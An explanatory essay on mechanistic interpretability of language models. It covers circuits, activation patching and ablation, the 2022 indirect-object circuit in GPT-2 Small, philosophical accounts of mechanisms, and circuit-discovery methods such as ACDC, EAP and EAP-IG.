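# The Limits of Circuit-Based Interpretability: Necessary Components and the Organisation of a Computation

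## Circuits, interventions and the two questions asked of a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output, whereas ordinary testing records only the network's answers. Much of the field concerns language models, and a large part of that work is a search for circuits, which are small sets of a network's parts, with the connections between them, on which one narrow behaviour depends, such as adding two numbers or finishing a sentence with the right name.

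Researchers find circuits by switching off part of a network, or overwriting its output, and measuring how the answer changes. These experiments show which parts a behaviour needs. But a researcher can have a full list of those parts and still not know how they work together, including what each step computes, what order the steps run in, and what each step passes to the next.

### The network as a graph

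Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, which the model's parts update one after another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that all the parts share.

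Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks both read from the stream and add to it. An attention head carries information from one token's position to another's. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, reads mostly from where the weights are large, and adds a transformed copy of what it read to the stream at the current position. Saying that a head "attends to" a token means only that the weight there is large. A head takes three inputs from the stream: queries and keys, which together determine the weights, and values, which it copies. An MLP block works on one position at a time, applies a nonlinear function to the vector there, and adds the result back to the stream.

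A layer has several heads side by side and then one MLP block. Write h(ℓ) for the stream after layer ℓ. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the stream once the layer's heads have added their outputs. Apply this to every layer in turn and the final stream comes out as a plain sum: the starting vector for the token, plus everything that every head and block has added along the way. From that sum at the last position the network computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score, and the higher it is, the more probable the network makes that token as the next one.

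Because components add to the residual stream rather than replace it, a head in layer 9 can still read the output of a head in layer 2. A transformer is therefore naturally drawn as a graph in which each component connects to every later one. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, has 144 attention heads (twelve in each of twelve layers) and twelve MLP blocks. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) adds the input and output as nodes and counts connections to each head's query, key and value inputs separately, giving 158 nodes and roughly 32,000 edges.

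One can also draw the graph with smaller units, for example by splitting each head by token position or an MLP block into single neurons. The choice of units limits what an analysis can find, because a graph whose smallest unit is the whole MLP block cannot show anything that happens inside one.

A circuit is a small subgraph of this computational graph that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, treat the word as an operational term, for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They add that the circuit one gets depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures success. Nothing in the definition mentions what the parts do. (Some researchers draw circuits with features as nodes, meaning patterns of activity that stand for a concept, but the circuits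 in question here consist of components.)

### Tasks and pairs of prompts

A task such as "adding numbers" is too vague to experiment on. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a task in this literature is a human idea that nobody specifies formally. Researchers represent the task with a dataset of prompts and their correct answers.

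The most studied task is indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, which appears once in the prompt, while the subject, "John", appears twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and generated 100,000 such sentences from fifteen templates, with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small scored the indirect object higher than the subject 99.3% of the time.

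Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. A component that raises both names' logits equally, say by favouring names over other words, leaves the difference unchanged. This lets the experiment focus on the components that affect the choice between Mary and John.

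Most experiments need a corrupted prompt as well as the clean prompt that elicits the behaviour. The corrupted prompt has the same form but differs in a detail that changes or removes the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several corruptions for this task, each of which exposes something different. The names in the clean sentence above occur in the order Mary, John, John.

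| Corrupted names | What differs from the clean prompt | What the comparison can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | The other name repeats | The identity and the position of the indirect object |
| John, Mary, Mary | The names trade places throughout | The identity of the indirect object, with its position fixed |
| Mary, John, Alice | No name repeats | Whatever depends on a repetition |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names are new | As many of the relevant components as possible |

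The comparison reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a pair of prompts about which country Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. An experiment on that pair will find components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss any component that establishes that the answer is a country, since that is true of both prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, that the corrupted input largely defines the task. For instance, if the corruption puts in a random third name, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which is not quite the task the researcher set out to study.

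### Activation patching

The activation of a component is the output it produces on a particular prompt. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three forward passes, that is, three complete runs from input to output:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
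2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream recomputes as usual.

If "Paris" returns in the third pass, that component's activation carries information that matters for the answer. The size of the effect is the patched run's logit difference minus the corrupted run's, divided by the clean run's logit difference minus the corrupted run's. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the answer. Repeating the third pass for each component maps these effects across the model.

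One can also patch in the opposite direction, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the version above denoising. Noising tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour.

Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which responds to the two words together. Noising shows that the behaviour depends on the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its saved activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Someone who ran only denoising would conclude that the neuron produces the behaviour alone.

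An ordinary patch changes the input to every later component, so it cannot distinguish a head that influences the output directly from one that works through another head. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, can make this distinction because it changes only what one component sends to a chosen target.

### Removing a component

Ablating a component means removing its contribution. The rest of the network still requires some input from it, so the experimenter has to supply a replacement, for which there are three common choices.

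Zero ablation replaces an activation with zero. It is the simplest kind of ablation and the hardest to justify, because zero has no special meaning inside a transformer. Later components may rely on the activation's average value as a kind of constant, which zero ablation also removes. Wang and colleagues tried it and got noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as the indirect object sentences but with three unrelated names. Every indirect object sentence contains a repeated name, so an average over those sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated.

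Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different prompt, usually the corrupted partner. It is noising, which an experimenter can apply to any number of components at once. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer it because more interpretability projects had used it. They also report a 2022 argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and averages take the network too far from activations that could really occur. A resampled activation is at least one that the component produces on some text.

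These choices can change the results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), varied the details of the ablation in small and reasonable ways and often got significantly different scores for the same circuits. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the prompt for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, and found different sets of important heads when they swapped a name than when they added random noise to it. Any report that a component is necessary should therefore specify the ablation and prompts used.

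### Scoring a circuit

The usual test of a whole circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both use this score:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference between the right and the wrong answer, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. If m(G) = 4, m(∅) = −1 and m(C) = 3, then f(C) = (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, which means the circuit recovers 80% of the difference in m between the empty circuit and the full model.

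The baseline is negative, at −1, because the ablated components usually carry activations from corrupted prompts. When those prompts favour the other name, a fully ablated model gives that name the higher logit, which makes the logit difference negative. Dividing 3 by 4 would give 0.75, but this would wrongly assume that the empty circuit has a logit difference of zero.

A ratio of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on the measure, and a ratio of 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. The ratio can also fall outside that range. In the same example, a circuit with a logit difference of 5 would have a ratio of 1.2, which can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Whether a ratio above 1 is good depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims, finding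 the components that help performance and finding all the components that affect it, and they score the two separately. The first score rises with the ratio, so higher is better. The second measures how far the ratio is from 1, so its best value is 0.

Papers measure faithfulness in different ways. Khadka compares the model's and the circuit's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas the formula above uses only two names. A faithfulness of 0.9 in one paper therefore cannot be compared with 0.9 in another without checking the measure, the ablation and the prompts.

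### The 2022 circuit in GPT-2 Small

The study by Wang and colleagues is the field's standard example. They started at the output and used path patching to find the heads that directly affected the logits, then worked backwards to the heads that affected those, and so on. At each stage they inspected what the heads attended to, guessed their function and designed experiments to test the guess. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes.

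At the second "John" in the example sentence, duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads produce a similar signal less directly, using information that previous token heads copy from each token to the next. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up these signals and reduce the attention that the name mover heads pay to "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the correct name; Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes. Backup name mover heads take over the copying when the ordinary name mover heads are disabled.

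Together, the heads carry out a procedure that one can describe without mentioning them: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that repeats, and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues also asked what the signal about the repeated name contains. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with different position information. This caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that resulted from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, with little information about which name it is.

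They judged the circuit by three criteria.

- **Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit performs as well as the full model. They measured it as a plain difference, not with the ratio above. The circuit fell short of the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the performance.
- **Completeness** asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses. Remove any group of heads from the circuit and the same group from the full model, and the two should still perform alike. A model with two parallel pathways for one job shows why this is needed, since a circuit containing only one of them can be perfectly faithful.
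- **Minimality** asks whether every head earns its place. For each head there should be some group of other heads whose removal leaves that head making a clear difference.

The circuit did well on minimality, since each head accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference in some setting. It failed completeness. Removing heads at random or by whole class revealed no problem, but a worst-case search found groups of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, so faithfulness alone would have given no reason to prefer the full circuit. Random removals, however, easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

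The study also left the MLP blocks running throughout. Removing every MLP block after the first layer destroyed the behaviour, so the 26 heads provide only the attention part of the explanation, and the MLPs' part is missing. Later work has also narrowed the scope of the study's findings. Rai and colleagues searched for separate circuits on variants of the task in GPT-2 Small and compared seven pairs. In each pair, at least one circuit did not remain faithful on the other's prompts.

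### Which components, and how they work together

The 2022 study addresses two questions with different methods. The first is which components the behaviour needs. Ablation and the faithfulness score address this question, and the answer is a list of heads or edges. The second is how the process is organised, including what each step computes, in what order, and what passes between the steps. The experiment on the position signal addresses the second question, because the heads were already known to matter but what they sent was not known. Barez and colleagues make this distinction by reserving "mechanism" for the organisation that produces a behaviour and treating a circuit as one way of describing it.

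An account of how a circuit is organised supports predictions that a list of its heads does not. If GPT-2 Small finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. They wrote that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit, given enough effort, and that they did not fully understand what the heads did on them.

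Researchers have mostly automated the search for which components a behaviour needs. Conmy and colleagues divide the search for a circuit into choosing a behaviour with its dataset and metric, choosing how detailed the graph should be, and patching until only the needed connections remain. Their program, ACDC, automates the patching. On a task where GPT-2 Small has to follow a year with a later one, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. Conmy and colleagues left people to work out afterwards what the remaining parts do. Khadka's system trains a single policy to prune the graph for many behaviours, and it too automates "the search alone".

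Researchers have begun to automate the interpretation of circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the components of six published circuits and had it design experiments to find each component's role. Its descriptions often agreed with the published ones. Some of that agreement is weak evidence, because the underlying model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the studies and some of the published labels are doubtful. For example, one head labelled a previous token head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases on general text. The agent also examined the components one at a time, and a language model then grouped the descriptions without running any further experiments. This produces an interpreted circuit, with a role for each part, but doesn't establish the order of the steps or what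 passes between them.

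## What a description of organisation says that a list of parts does not

Suppose a sealed device contains two boxes in a row. One box doubles the number it receives and the other triples it, but nobody outside knows which comes first. If the input is 5, the output is 30, which doesn't reveal the order because 5 × 2 × 3 and 5 × 3 × 2 are both 30.

An experimenter might remove one box at a time and join the wires so that the number passes straight through. Without the doubling box, the device returns 15. Without the tripling box, it returns 10. Both boxes are therefore necessary, but the results are the same whichever box comes first. Other kinds of ablation don't reveal the order either. If the experimenter fixes the doubling box's output at zero, the device returns 0 in both orders. If they replace that output with the one the box produces when the device's input is 7, the device returns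 42 in both orders.

The experimenter can find the order of the boxes by overwriting the number on the wire between them with 10. If the doubling box comes first, the wire was already carrying 10, so the device still returns 30. If the tripling box comes first, the wire was carrying 15, and the doubling box now receives 10 instead, so the device returns 20.

Setting the wire to 10 works only if the experimenter knows how the wire represents numbers. In a neural network the wire would carry a vector, and nobody knows in advance which vector stands for 10. The experimenter could instead copy in whatever the wire carries when the input is 7, but then the device returns 42 in either order, so the experiment again doesn't show which order it uses.

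A circuit diagram with edges is better than a list of boxes because it shows which box feeds the other, but it doesn't show what the boxes compute. Suppose the first box adds 5 instead of doubling. With an input of 5, removing it still leaves 15, removing the tripling box still leaves 10, and writing 10 on the wire still gives 30. An input of 6 would reveal the difference, since the result is 36 if the first box doubles and 33 if it adds 5. The edge also doesn't show what passes along it. The diagram would look the same if the wire carried the logarithm of the number, with the first box adding log 2 and the second adding log 3.

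A description of how a computation is organised must include five things, and a circuit diagram contains only some of them. The table lists them for the device and for the 2022 account of how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names.

| What to supply | In the device | In GPT-2 Small's choice between Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate quantities | 10, on the way from 5 to 30 | The position of the repeated name |
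| Operations | Double; triple | Detect the repetition; reduce attention to that name; copy the other name |
| Order | Doubling first | Detection, then reduced attention, then copying |
| Routing | The first box feeds only the second | The signal goes from the second "John" to the end of the sentence |
| Predictions for untried cases | An input of 6 gives 36 | Repeating both names causes errors |

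The predictions follow from the other four, and they make the account testable.

### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

Philosophers worked out much of this distinction by studying biology. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Entities are the parts, such as a neuron or a receptor, and activities are what the parts do, such as binding or opening. A description needs both because, as they write, pneumonia disappears because of what penicillin does, not because of the penicillin itself. Organisation includes the location and orientation of the parts and the order, rate and duration of their activities.

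If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, the explanation is in the arrows. An arrow is a gap if nobody can say what specific activity it stands for. Machamer and colleagues call a description with such gaps a sketch. They contrast it with a schema, which is also abstract but can be filled in with known parts and activities. By that standard, a circuit is a sketch if its edges show only that one head affects another.

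One of their historical cases shows what a sketch can leave out. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It included the energy supply, the activation of the amino acids, and the microsomes, the place where the cell assembles them. What distinguishes one protein from another is largely the order of its amino acids, and nothing in the diagram put them in order. (Zamecnik recalled in 1999 that his group had known DNA must have some role.)

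In 1954 James Watson adapted an idea of the physicist George Gamow to fill the gap. He proposed that RNA had holes of different shapes, and that each amino acid fell into the hole that fitted it. This would have put the amino acids in the right order, but it was wrong. Biologists soon found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, differs little between species whose DNA differs greatly, so it was unlikely to have the holes for such different proteins. The order depends on hydrogen bonds between messenger RNA and the transfer RNAs that deliver the amino acids.

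Watson's proposal was a complete and intelligible account of how cells might order amino acids. Machamer and colleagues accept that a false description can make a phenomenon intelligible, and distinguish how something might work from how it actually works. Someone who gives every attention head in a circuit a sensible role has so far shown only how the circuit might work.

They also point out that every field stops its explanations at some level. Molecular biologists rarely go below molecules and chemical bonds. Likewise, one interpretability researcher may be content with "this head copies the name", while another wants to know how the head's weights do the copying. A description can explain organisation well without reaching the lowest level, as long as it has no gaps at its own level.

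A description can be abstract without being general. The scheme in which DNA makes RNA and RNA makes protein holds for most species. The scheme for some viruses, which has only the step from RNA to protein, is equally abstract but holds for far fewer cases. Similarly, a short description that explains what a language model does without mentioning components could hold for only a few kinds of prompt.

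### A test of which parts belong

In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed the mutual manipulability test for deciding which parts belong to a mechanism. Roughly, a part belongs if changing what it does changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes what the part does. Critics objected that the second condition is incoherent because the whole contains the part, so one cannot intervene on the whole and leave the part alone to see whether it responds.

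Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answer by treating the whole as a process that runs from an input to an output. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. To show that a certain neuron belongs to the mechanism, it is enough to do three experiments:

1. Touch the head while silencing the neuron, and find that the worm's retreat fails or changes.
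2. Stimulate the neuron directly, and find that the worm retreats.
3. Touch the head, and find that the neuron is active while the worm retreats.

The activity in the first two experiments must also match the activity in the third, in kind and in size. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair never does, so an effect that appears only under extreme stimulation doesn't count. Researchers who prefer resampling ablation similarly want replacement activations that could really occur.

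Both boxes in the multiplying device pass this test, whichever comes first. The test shows that each box lies between the input and the output, as intended, but not which box is nearer the input.

A part can also belong to a mechanism and still fail the test. Removing one of a person's kidneys may produce no change, because the other takes over. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 Small create the same difficulty. Craver and colleagues also cite a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting that holds the spindle between the pedals. Without it the pedals are useless, but nobody can drive the bicycle forward by acting on the bracket. The researchers therefore present passing the test as sufficient but not necessary for showing that a part belongs.

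*Rethinking interlevel experiments*, a later critique, argues that the revised test reduces being part of a mechanism to lying on a causal path. Philosophers who want a special relation between parts and wholes may object to this. It matters less for circuits, because circuit researchers are looking for a path from input to output.

### Marr's levels

The vision scientist David Marr sorted questions about a computation into levels. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) proposed four levels, and *Vision* (Marr, 1982) used the three that became standard. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents the quantities involved and what steps it takes. The implementation level concerns the physical material that carries out those steps.

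Marr used the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, as one example in *Representing Visual Information*. The theory of the transform belongs to the computational level, and the various procedures for calculating it belong to the algorithmic level. In *Vision* he compared a formula, a piece of retina and a silicon chip, all of which he thought carried out roughly the same operation on an image. The most general description of what they do is the same for all three, even though they are made of different things.

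The two versions of the multiplying device are identical at the computational level, since both multiply by six, but they differ at the algorithmic level. Whether the boxes contain gears or transistors is an implementation detail. Most of the organisation described so far in this report is algorithmic, while a list of heads is closer to implementation.

The levels constrain one another. Marr thought that the computational theory was fairly independent of the other levels, but that the choice of algorithm depends on the hardware. Poggio later wrote that it was time to re-emphasise the connections between levels. In GPT-2 Small, for example, attention heads can read only from the current position and earlier ones, which rules out any algorithm that needs information from later positions.

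Applying the levels to a trained network takes some work. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that one could call the network's vectors its representations and the forward pass its algorithm, but that this would be true but useless. They divide the task into finding out what the vectors represent and which operations the network performs on them. The logarithmic version of the device shows why both are needed, since someone who knew only that each box adds a constant would not guess that the device multiplies.

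Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include the algorithmic level in their standard for explanations. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer closely match the model's over a given set of inputs. "Triple, then double" is behaviourally faithful to a device that doubles and then triples, but for an input of 5 it predicts 15 on the middle wire, where the device has 10.

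A proposed algorithm such as "discard the repeated name" does not predict any activations until someone specifies which vectors stand for the repeated name and where in the model they occur, so tests of the algorithm have to begin with that specification.

### What makes one explanation better than another

Two research teams studied the same small algorithmic task and arrived at mechanisms that could not both be right, although each explanation looked valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from this case in *Evaluating Explanations* and collect explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Two of these virtues are accuracy, the probability that an explanation assigns to the data it was built on, and fruitfulness, the probability it assigns to new data.

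A good explanation is also hard to vary. One way to score an explanation E is log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc is its accuracy and k its complexity. E is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. The explanation "this head copies names" fails this test if researchers keep having to add exceptions to it.

Co-explanation is how well an explanation ties separate results together:

CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

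One explanation is that the device multiplies by a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. Under this explanation, the probability that 5 becomes 30 is 1/10, and so is the probability that 6 becomes 36. The probability of both is also 1/10, because both require a multiplier of 6. The ratio of this joint probability to the product of the separate probabilities is (1/10) / (1/100) = 10. If the two results were independent, the ratio would be 1 and the score 0.

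Under this formula, even the exact explanation, that the device multiplies by six, scores 0, because it makes every result certain and so its ratio is also 1. Co-explanation therefore cannot rank explanations by itself and has to be read alongside accuracy.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations well on accuracy and falsifiability. They rate them poorly on co-explanation and appeal to general laws, because researchers mostly study circuits one at a time and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. This criticism applies most strongly to bare lists of components, which give no basis for predictions about other tasks. Operations can recur, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that models reuse induction heads across many tasks.

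### Whether an interpreted circuit is already enough

One can object that the contrast is a matter of degree, because a circuit with a role for every part and a meaning for every edge would already describe organisation. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) defines a system's functional organisation as the organised activities of its relevant components, and its main example is a circuit.

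The circuit detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. It spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. Researchers found that its early neurons respond to simple edge patterns, later ones combine these into lines and early curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. They then followed this description to set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

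Kästner and Crook regard the rebuilt circuit as a severe test. Similar responses alone would be weaker evidence, since a device with its boxes in the wrong order can also give the right answers. But the researchers had already traced the connections back layer by layer, which gave them evidence about the steps in between.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also treat circuits as a form of organisation. They attribute "principled understanding" to a model when it stops relying on memorised facts and develops a compact circuit that connects them. A memorising network has necessary parts too, so they are plainly interested in how the parts work together.

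Some people count a circuit description as successful when it is complete enough to rebuild the behaviour from. They are right that no sharp line separates such a description from an account of organisation. But many interpreted circuits are much less complete, especially when researchers have labelled the heads one by one without testing what passes between them. A higher-level account also doesn't name the components, so it can be true of two models that use different heads.

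### Starting from the top, or asking only for results

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that researchers should not begin with components. Large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists study without following individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, so a paragraph about them must leave almost everything out, including the unusual cases in which the model is most likely to be dangerous. They also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

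Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott would consider it a success if researchers could reliably detect and change such properties, even if they could not explain the individual steps.

Their argument from size is strongest against attempts to explain an entire model. The aim of a circuit study is to explain one behaviour, which may be simple even if the model is not. The point about unusual cases is more serious, but it applies to any short description, including a top-down one. They also observe that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, and conclude that how components are organised is more informative than the components in isolation. That is a good argument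 against relying on lists of necessary parts, but it gives no reason to stop studying organisation.

A pragmatist would go further and judge an explanation only by whether it helps people predict and control the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a version of this, which they call pragmatic utility, as one of several virtues of a good explanation. One of their examples is using an explanation to make a model unlearn something.

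By the pragmatist's standard, "it multiplies by six" is a fully successful description for anyone who only feeds numbers into the device and reads off the results. Knowing the order of the boxes becomes useful when someone wants to change the number on the middle wire or replace one of the boxes. Suppose the input is 5 and the doubling box is replaced with a box that adds 5. The result is 30 if the new box comes first and 20 if it comes second.

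## Finding a circuit, and how the choices made shape the result

Researchers have to find the parts of a network before they can work out how those parts fit together. Finding them takes at least five decisions: which behaviour and prompts to study, which corrupted prompts to compare them with, what size of part to look for, how to score each part, and how high a score a part needs to stay in the circuit. Each decision has several defensible options, and choosing a different one can change most of the circuit.

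### Behaviour, corruption and unit

It is safest to start with a narrow behaviour because, as Conmy and colleagues point out, a vague one tends to involve a mixture of circuits, which is harder to interpret. In Greater-Than, a typical narrow task, GPT-2 Small is given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and has to continue with a number above 41. The score is the total probability of the numbers above 41 minus the total probability of the rest.

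*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) corrupts these prompts by changing the last two digits of the first year to 01. Matched pairs like this are the best choice when researchers can write them. For many behaviours they can't, so they compare each activation with zero or with an average instead.

Corrupted activations are usually easier to justify than zeros, but they don't always give a better circuit. Conmy and colleagues tested their pruning algorithm, ACDC, on two tiny transformers that run known programs, so they knew the right circuits in advance. ACDC did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

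Choosing the units of a circuit involves a trade-off between detail and size. Whole attention heads and MLP blocks keep the graph small, and a researcher can often guess what a head does from where it attends. Single neurons give more detail, but there are far more of them. A third option is to use learned features, which a separate network extracts from the activations.

### Pruning one edge at a time

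ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges in turn:

1. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, and keep every replacement made so far.
2. Run the model and compare its next-token probabilities with those of the untouched model.
3. If the mismatch has grown by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.

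In symbols, ACDC removes edge e when

D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ,

where G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less well. Because τ limits the damage from each removal and not the total, the final circuit still needs its own faithfulness test.

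ACDC is attractive because it bases every decision on a real intervention, made with the earlier removals in place. The result therefore depends on the order of the tests. If two heads can each do the same job, ACDC may drop whichever it tests first and keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed their results.

ACDC's main drawback is that it is slow. It has to run the model again for every edge, which means about 32,000 runs over the prompts for GPT-2 Small. Because it tests each edge once, the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) write in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Even so, ACDC is too slow for large models.

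### Estimating all the edges at once

Syed and colleagues proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of each patch without carrying it out. It relies on gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes when an activation changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for every component. The score for the edge from component u to component v is

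EAP(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(s),

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, s is the clean prompt, L is a loss such as the negative of the logit difference, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input of v. The input of v is a sum of earlier outputs, so the same gradient serves every edge into v. Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts are enough to score the whole graph.

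The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, because an edge that works against the right answer is still part of the computation. The researcher also chooses how many edges to keep. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that contained 1–2% of the model's edges and recovered at least 85% of its performance.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which people had already found circuits, and EAP recovered those circuits better on two of them. Its scores were still poor estimates of the true patching effects. On a task about completing Python documentation, a straight-line fit between the two accounted for only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27). EAP apparently ranks edges well enough to pick out many of the strong ones without measuring their effects accurately. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most of the graph and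 then running ACDC on the rest, which improved the result on the Python task.

EAP makes errors because it assumes that the output measure changes linearly with an activation. Suppose the measure rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. The activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching in the corrupted value lowers the measure by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates the effect as (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 and would discard an edge that matters.

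Hanna and colleagues fixed this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the vectors that represent the tokens of the clean prompt s and the corrupted prompt s′:

EAP-IG(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)), for k = 1, …, m.

They found that m = 5 was enough. If the activation in the example moves evenly from 0 to 2, the five gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true −1. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its loss. EAP cannot, because the clean model's divergence from itself is at its minimum of zero, where every gradient is also zero.

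On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG found circuits that were at least as faithful as EAP's, though real patching sometimes beat both. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested larger models, with more than 160 million parameters, and matched EAP-IG's circuits to the size of ACDC's. EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's.

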